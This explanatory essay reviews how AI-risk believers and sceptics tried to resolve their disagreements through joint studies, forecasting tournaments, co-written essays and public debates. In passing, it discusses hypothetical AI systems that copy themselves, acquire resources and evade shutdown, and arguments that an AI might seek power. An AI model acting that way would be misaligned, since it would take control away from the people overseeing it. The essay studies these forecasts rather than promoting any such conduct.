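In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree run a study together instead of only exchanging arguments. This differs from the 2025 essay that some AI-risk believers and sceptics wrote together, which did not involve a joint test. Running a study together also addresses one likely cause of disagreement hardening, because people have less reason to distrust evidence they helped to collect.

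Scientists who finish a joint project with colleagues who disagree with them usually think it was worth the effort, but few abandon their theory. On AI risk, where no experiment can settle the main question, most of the disagreement remained after two months of moderated collaboration.

### Kahneman's idea in practice

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was an early champion of the method. In 1998, Kahneman, Gilovich and Medvec published a paper on regret subtitled "a debate and partial resolution". Kahneman argued in 2003 that such projects would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product". In 2005, he and four other researchers tested competing models of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

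Few scientists have followed this advice. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, searched for collaborations in 2022 and contacted everyone involved in 18 projects, including the one on political rigidity by Bowes and colleagues. They received replies from 29 of the 87 people, covering 13 projects.

About 34 percent of respondents described a change in their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24 percent said there had been none, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in this last group said the project had shown when each theory holds. One respondent said that people rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider".

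No respondent said the results supported their opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed enough. Perhaps those whose theories did well were more likely to reply, or perhaps people can interpret results in their own favour even when they helped design the test.

Everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, so the survey can't show how often collaborations collapse. Like the students in the death penalty experiment, respondents also judged afterwards how much their own beliefs had changed, and nobody had recorded those beliefs beforehand.

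The survey is more informative about whether people value the method. Most respondents rated their joint study above their other work, and nobody rated it lower. Most found it harder than an ordinary project, but 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances. Serious conflict was rare, possibly because many projects had a neutral arbiter. Arbiters described pausing heated meetings and negotiating with each side separately. One analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

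Agreeing on a test can also make it less decisive. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, points out that every theory needs to make a prediction about the result. The sides may therefore settle on a question that is peripheral to some of the theories, and a losing side can then give up its prediction and keep its theory.

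### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tested whether experts could persuade each other about threats to humanity. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments on near-term events, and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

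*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants went through four stages over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, but not both. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

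Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that AI experts and superforecasters hardly persuaded each other. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Their estimates for an AI-caused catastrophe were 12 percent and 2.13 percent. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every potential cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI.

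Critics thought the tournament had not been a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a few months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing dozens of other questions. One participant reported that engagement within teams had dwindled. Another said they had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

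### Eight weeks with a smaller group

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a follow-up in April and May 2023 partly to answer these criticisms. They published the results in 2024.

They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the risk of extinction caused by AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 believers, whom they called "concerned" and expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. This group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. To find them, the team started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

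Participants argued on an online forum, and moderators stepped in when a discussion became combative. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. The researchers moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

They also gave the sceptics essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on AI risk, and most sceptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median believer spent 31. Even 31 hours is more than a hundred times as long as a typical conversation in the experiments with strangers or chatbots.

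The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year.

| | At the start | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median believer | 25% | 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
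| Gap in log-odds | 5.8 | 5.3 |

In percentage points, the gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the believers came down. But this scale makes any change in the sceptics' tiny estimates nearly invisible. Log-odds give more weight to proportional changes:

Start: ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.001/0.999) = −1.10 + 6.91 ≈ 5.8

End: ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.0012/0.9988) = −1.39 + 6.72 ≈ 5.3

On this scale, the gap shrank by only 8 percent. The median believer's odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 208 times at the end.

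The averages converged even less. The believers' average fell from 28.4 to 23.8 percent, but the sceptics' also fell, from 0.54 to 0.46 percent. In log-odds, the gap between the averages went from 4.3 to 4.2, which looks more like both groups updating in parallel than moving toward each other.

Some of this movement had causes outside the discussions. Six believers lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

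The study had no control group, so nobody knows how far similar people would have moved if they had only followed the news that spring. The researchers also picked people for their extreme views, which makes some regression to the mean likely. With 11 people on each side, one or two unusual participants can noticeably change the results.

The believers were recruited through the funder's staff and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long taken AI risk seriously. Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters. The result may therefore not apply to machine-learning researchers who reject the case for AI risk on technical grounds, or to people who have no firm opinion.

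### Did they misunderstand each other?

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The believers' version of the sceptics' case was close to the sceptics' own. Both included the points that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical, and that people could probably bring dangerous systems under control.

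The sceptics also summarised the believers' case well. They mentioned rapid progress, companies' incentives to be careless, and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that they had left out an argument on the believers' own list, that survival would require many things to go right.

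This was an easier test than the ideological Turing test on Brexit, vaccines and veganism, because the researchers compared the lists themselves instead of asking opponents to rate them blind. Some participants also said the other group had misunderstood their arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, but "moderate" fits better.

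*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject might make people worry, but people who already worry are more likely to read about it. In the follow-up, the sceptics spent weeks learning the case for AI risk, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. Lack of familiarity therefore can't explain much of their disagreement, though it may explain more of the disagreement among AI experts in general.

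Participants mostly got on. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the 11 believers were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. The researchers did not measure warmth towards the other group before and after the project, so it is unclear whether it made anyone like their opponents more.

### Could events by 2030 settle the matter?

Two people may disagree about 2100 because they expect different things in the next few years. If so, they should converge as those years go by. To test this, Rosenberg's team and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising ones into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each. Nearly all had to have an answer by 2030.

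For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their probability of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated what that probability would be if the event didn't happen.

They called their measure of how much an answer would change one person's view the value of information (VOI). Suppose someone's probability of catastrophe is p. It would become q if the event happened and r if it didn't, and the person thinks the event has probability c. The published figures fit a standard formula, in which the size of a change from p to q is

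D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and the value of information is the average size of the two possible changes, weighted by their probabilities:

VOI = c × D(q, p) + (1 − c) × D(r, p).

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28 percent if that happened and fall to 15.7 percent if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10,

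VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.0045.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers divided it by the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For Alice, that knowledge is worth 0.217, so the question is worth about 2 percent as much. Even 2 percent would have made it one of the better questions for the believers.

Another measure, the value of discrimination, compares how much two people disagree now with how much they would disagree, on average, once they knew the answer to a question. The top-scoring question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one believer and one sceptic.

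The median pair were a sceptic and a believer with the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a probability of 15 percent and Yael 31.5 percent. The researchers' method of combining these gives 22.2 percent, so the expected gap is

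0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

The gap would therefore shrink by about 1 point out of 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35 percent, or 1.2 points, because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

### Why the best crux did so little

The table shows why a well-chosen question can leave so much disagreement. Bad news would make both people more worried, but Yael's worry would rise much more than Blake's, so the gap in percentage points would widen. Good news would narrow the gap, but Yael would still be at 19.4 percent.

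Yael also can't expect to be persuaded, because by Yael's own probabilities the two possible future estimates average 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 ≈ 22.9 percent, the same as Yael's current estimate. By Blake's probabilities, they average about 21.1 percent. The expected narrowing in percentage points therefore comes from their disagreement about how likely the finding is.

An ideal crux is a question where two people agree on what each answer would mean but strongly disagree about which answer is likely. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk at 1 percent and another who puts it at 40. Both would raise their estimate to 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and lower it to almost zero if it didn't. The first gives such growth a 1 percent chance and the second gives it 44 percent, so learning the answer would bring them close to agreement. Blake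 and Yael differ mainly over what the evidence would mean, so no single test result can bring them together in this way.

Low estimates also limit how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent, since a tenth of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. Things could also go wrong in the 70 years between 2030 and 2100. The researchers asked about one event at a time, so several surprises together might change minds much more. There may also be better questions that nobody suggested.

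The two groups also wanted different information. The table shows each question's median value as a percentage of a crystal ball's value.

| Event by 2030 | Believers | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 2.43 | 0.00 |
| Major powers at war for at least a year | 2.04 | 0.00 |
| A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51 | 0.01 |
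| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5 percent or more | 0.43 | 1.15 |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is over 90 percent likely by 2100 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Average US economic growth of at least 4 percent a year | 0.00 | 0.00 |

This pattern fits their reasons for disagreeing. Many sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone, so lethal technology mattered to them. Believers were more worried about whether anyone could control a powerful AI, so progress on alignment mattered more to them. Some popular topics, such as whether governments would require tests of AI systems, made no difference to the median person on either side.

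Each group's best question was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. This need not be conformity, because a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust would suggest that convincing new evidence had appeared. But the question of whether alignment researchers would become less worried would probably widen the gap. If they did, the median sceptic would not react, while the believer in the median pair would fall from 30 to 15 percent. If they didn't, that believer would rise to about 34 percent. Both people in the pair thought the researchers would probably not become less worried.

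These rankings are fragile. When believers first spent ten minutes on a question about two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people, their median estimate of catastrophe if this happened was 37 percent. In the version that took about an hour, the median was 17 percent, below their usual estimate. People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Believers generally didn't expect new policies to affect their estimates much, but several lowered theirs during the project because of the political response to AI.

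### Do they disagree about AI or about timing?

The groups were much closer on some long-term questions. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median believer 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. The groups also gave similar probabilities to a broad set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and a severe drop in well-being.

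| When a bad outcome occurs | Believers | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time by 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. These figures suggest that part of the disagreement is about timing. The median believer expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and three sceptics answered "never".

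But the similar totals combine very different outcomes, which makes the groups look closer than they are. The median believer gave a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, compared with 0.02 percent for the median sceptic. The sceptics were slightly more worried that people would misuse AI and cause a large drop in well-being (4 percent compared with 2). Also, nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead.

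Sceptics expected AI to spread slowly because they thought that many important tasks might still need humans and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4 percent among believers. Believers thought AI would speed up its own development and could act through people and computer systems without robots.

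The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Sceptics argued that only a small share of its possible goals would involve killing everyone. Believers replied that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown might help AI systems achieve very different goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Humans could then get in the way of even an AI with a harmless goal.

### A difference in how they reason

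Rosenberg and colleagues think the disagreement also has causes outside AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Believers thought AI would be too new for past trends to be much use. They compared humanity's position with that of the large animals that died out on most continents when humans arrived.

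Both groups used arguments with several steps, but they began from opposite ends. One believer observed that sceptics list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while believers list what would have to go right for it to survive. An invented example shows how much this can matter. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 25 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is

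0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

If survival requires five things to go right, and each has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23, or 23 percent.

These are close to the two groups' initial medians, although every number in the example sounds moderate. Neither list is the natural way to describe the problem, and a person can make extinction seem less likely by adding steps to the first or more likely by adding steps to the second. This is also why it matters that the sceptics' summary left out the argument about survival. People who can repeat an opponent's individual points may still not see how they add up to a high estimate.

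Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. One noted that believers may trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI. Another suggested that the difference follows from the positions themselves, because people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while sceptics can point out that it never has. The style of reasoning would then result from the disagreement rather than cause it. To help separate the two explanations, Rosenberg and colleagues propose checking whether the same people also differ in how much they trust theoretical arguments in other debates.

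### Whose forecasts have been better?

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), shows that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

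| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert had expected it in 2030. Experts were closer on AI but further off on some climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

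Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow changes, which suits such rules.

The institute also found no significant relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so an outsider can't settle the dispute by trusting whoever has forecast best so far. Four results on AI are too few to show who understands the technology better, especially since faster progress in general would have improved all four scores.

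The believers' better record on the speed of AI may not persuade the sceptics either, even if it continues. The sceptics in the follow-up already expected very capable AI by 2100. When the researchers asked how an advance in AI's coding ability by 2030 would affect their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, the sceptics' median was 0.12 percent whether the advance happened or not. The believers' median was 25 percent if it happened and 16 percent if it didn't.

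## What have public exchanges between AI-risk believers and sceptics achieved?

The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration argued in private and under aliases. Other believers and sceptics have argued in public, where speakers may care more about persuading the audience than persuading each other. The best-documented exchange, in 2025, produced a long list of shared predictions and policies but left the central dispute unresolved. Some speakers have since changed their forecasts, though they mostly credit events rather than their opponents. Audience surveys at two public events found small shifts in opposite directions, and neither is strong evidence.

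### Two forecasts, twelve days apart

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues predicted in *AI 2027* (3 April 2025) that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. They wrote a detailed story with two endings, one in which AI development slows down and one in which the race continues. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to reach human-level general ability, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

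On 15 April, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expected AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and rejected the idea that it is something like a separate species.

*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the website Second Thoughts, describes the main difference. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) emerges in a research lab that is fairly isolated from the rest of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on real-world use. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step takes time, however clever the original invention.

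### A critique that missed its target

Members of the two teams debated three times. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, then wrote a long critique, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, for his team, the AI Futures Project.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that organisations adopt AI slowly when mistakes are costly. For example, most tools for predicting who will reoffend still use decades-old statistics. Alexander replied that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI is adopted, not the most cautious. In one study he cited, 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to organise it.

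Alexander's biggest disagreement was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up research further. The *AI 2027* team expected this to begin within two to ten years and to make most present-day limits on AI irrelevant. Alexander also complained that Narayanan and Kapoor would not say when they expected AI to transform the world. He guessed that they meant 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the time between industrialisation and electrification.

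In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called the critique a good-faith effort that "mostly talks past us". They declined to answer it point by point because they thought they would probably talk past Alexander in turn.

They explained this by describing the two positions as worldviews. A worldview, in their sense, includes assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, methods of reasoning, predictions and possibly values. These reinforce each other, so a claim that makes sense within one worldview can look foolish from within another.

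Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI would not predict elections and other political events much better than trained teams of people with simple software. Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be, so it would be strange if the limit were at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had meant what trained people can do with their tools, including AI, rather than biological ability, so the human level rises as the tools improve.

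This clears up a misunderstanding but makes the prediction harder to test, because better AI also improves the people it competes with. They had made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since out-persuaded elite debaters in the British text conversations, but people who change their minds about a policy are not necessarily acting against their interests. Both sides could therefore claim the result fits their view.

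The two sides also disagreed about which questions their dispute depended on. Alexander was surprised that the original essay hardly discussed recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor said they had left it out because they think the main obstacles are outside the AI system, in building products and getting people to use them, and an AI that improves its own design would not remove those obstacles. The groups in the 2023 collaboration also differed over which questions were decisive.

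Narayanan and Kapoor also told readers not to move toward their view because GPT-5 had disappointed people, or away from it because of a future breakthrough. Their framework is about how fast AI affects society, not how fast it improves. This position is consistent, but it leaves opponents unsure what evidence would count against the framework.

Alexander's critique partly supports the idea of separate worldviews. Alexander calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic" and says the team's strongest answer is everything it has published. But separate worldviews can't be the whole explanation, because the two sides wrote an essay together two months later.

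### Why conversation worked better

Narayanan and Kapoor offered to continue in moderated conversations, a format they had used eight to ten times in the previous year with good results. They said that each side can understand the other much more easily in a live conversation, and that editing before publication makes people more willing to ask stupid questions, because they know the public won't hear them.

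Conversation can correct a mistake quickly. In a November 2026 podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the host introduced Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected this, saying that humans will probably lose control to misaligned AI unless AI companies slow down substantially. In an essay, the host might have argued against the wrong position for several pages.

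So far, the preference for moderated conversation is based only on the impressions of two participants. The conversations were live, moderated and edited, and nobody has tested which of these helped. People who already got on well may also have been more likely to agree to take part.

The written critique may have failed to engage with the other side's reasoning, but it doesn't seem to have damaged relations. In it, AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "excellent discussion partners" and "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". It also lists policies that both sides support, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

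### What they agreed on

In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a third author of *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre on technology and security. They and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted an essay from conversations with both teams, and the others rewrote it until they felt it represented their views.

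The result was *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published on 12 November. Much of it depends on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply. The first five rows of the table are predictions and the other six are about policy.

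| Shared position | What they still disagreed about |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Whether it will stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether anyone can build it without long experience of real-world use |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests) | How much this says about automating real jobs |
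| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | How long these failures will last |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more it could matter |
| Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards would work against strong AGI |
| Today's AI should not control critical systems | Whether future AI could, with enough proof that it is safe |
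| Developers should accept independent audits and report on safety, and whistleblowers need stronger protection | No stated disagreement |
| Governments need the expertise to follow AI development | No stated disagreement |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | No stated disagreement |
| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would lead to superintelligence |

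The shared policies are probably the most useful result, because governments could adopt them without first deciding who is right about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in September that agreement on policy mattered more to them than agreement on beliefs. But both sides had already supported several of these measures, so the essay mainly made existing agreement visible.

Some of the agreement on predictions resolves less than it appears to. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived soon. They still disagree about when strong AGI will arrive, which was much of the original argument. They also remain far apart on employment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while *AI 2027* puts the chance of strong AGI within ten years at more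 than half.

Agreement about the next few years also makes the dispute harder to settle. Suppose both worldviews give an 80 percent chance that AI will match experts on today's benchmarks by 2028. If it happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the two worldviews by

0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1,

so an undecided observer learns nothing about which is right. Only an event that the two worldviews consider unequally likely can help. The joint essay ends by saying that its authors are working on measurements that could tell the two futures apart.

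*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, May 2026) introduced CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that tests AI on long, messy real-world tasks instead of neatly specified ones that a computer can grade. These tests could help measure the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness. But nobody who wrote *AI 2027* is among the paper's 18 authors, so CRUX doesn't appear to be the joint project that the essay promised.

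One shared prediction in the joint essay, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks too cautious. By March 2026, Kestin and Soares (2026) had cited novel contributions by AI to theoretical physics in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

### Did the speakers change their minds?

Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their median dates for strong AGI later. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. This brought them slightly closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, but they attributed the change to events and improvements in their forecasting model. A year later, Kokotajlo told Patel that companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

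On the other side, Narayanan now gives self-improvement more prominence. The September reply said the framework applied even if AI improved itself. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. This may be mainly a change of emphasis, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in 2025 that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. Narayanan also still argued that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

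There is a longer record of Kokotajlo's discussions with Ege Erdil, a researcher with much longer timelines. In *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue that Habryka hosted in November 2023, the two and Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

They also looked for cruxes, and all three said they would expect transformative AI sooner if AI became much better at transfer learning, which means using what it learned on one task to learn another quickly. For example, an AI trained on one type of video game might soon master a different type. But about a year and a half later, in a podcast with Barnett, Erdil said the most informative surprise had been the income of AI companies. In the dialogue, Erdil had expected leading companies to earn $30 billion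 to $100 billion a year in about a decade. By the time of the podcast, 2028 or 2029 seemed more likely. Erdil had also been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics.

Erdil's estimate for remote jobs had by then fallen from 40 years to about 30. In November 2026, according to Patel, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, 14 years away. The milestones differ a little, but Erdil has moved a long way toward Kokotajlo, whose expectations are close to what they were in 2023. Erdil seems to have changed position mostly because of events. The dialogue still helped because it left Erdil with specific predictions to check, and people who never write down a forecast can easily forget that they were surprised.

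Patel expected a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo in 2026 and was surprised by how much they agreed on. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. They agreed that either probability was high enough to need a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary. They still disagreed about how well powerful AI systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice.

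This is encouraging, but someone who gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving within about two years is not a typical sceptic. The conversation shows that people can agree on what to do despite different probabilities, at least when both probabilities are high. It is less informative about engagement with someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent.

### A debate with a vote

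Public debaters also try to change the minds of their audience. In June 2023, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued before a Canadian audience that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not.

In the first vote at the Munk Debate on artificial intelligence, 67 percent of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark and 33 percent with the sceptics, LeCun and Mitchell. Of the audience, 92 percent said the debate might change their minds. The final vote was 64 to 36, which the organiser's page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023), lists as a 3-point swing and a win for the sceptics.

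The swing could easily be an accident of who voted at the end. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that the voting system failed at the end and the organisers collected the final votes by email. The number of people who replied is not known. If 300 had, and they were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error on the second result would be about 5 points in either direction. But people who answer an email after a debate are unlikely to be a random sample.

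Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes show only a net shift of 3 points. If 10 percent had switched to the sceptics and 7 percent had switched the other way, the result would have moved by the same amount, even though 17 percent had changed sides. Nobody can tell how many people switched without matching each person's votes from before and after the debate.

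A single yes-or-no vote also does not show which argument persuaded people. In von Wendt's summary, LeCun thought that superintelligence was possible but people would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought AI would remain less capable than humans for a long time. Someone who switched to their side might have accepted one of these arguments and rejected the other.

Von Wendt, who supports taking the risk seriously and admits to being heavily biased, thought Bengio and Tegmark had far better arguments. A reader who commented on the post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points. Both may have judged the arguments by whether they agreed with the conclusion, like the students in the death penalty experiment. Yet the reader reported moving toward Bengio's view because the other side had said nothing new. Von Wendt came away with a better opinion of LeCun but still disagreed with him,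 another case of feelings changing while beliefs stayed the same.

### The Harvard survey

Kestin and Soares matched people's answers from before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The event was about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

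Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the researchers averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Estimates went up for 29 people, down for 6 and stayed the same for 54. The average change is about the same as if three in ten people had moved up one 20-point step and the rest had not changed their estimates. Average confidence in these estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Changes in the estimates depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject.

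| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The most likely explanation is that newcomers had more to learn from an hour's discussion, since people who had read about the subject for years had probably heard most of the arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that training on human writing helps AI understand human values. But only two of the ten experts changed their views, which could easily be chance.

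The survey had no control group, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the event. Attendees had just listened to a speaker argue that AI is dangerous, and some may have felt they ought to agree, although their answers were anonymous. The researchers waited until after the event to ask attendees how much they had already known, and those who found the arguments new and convincing may have been more likely to say they had known little. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study.

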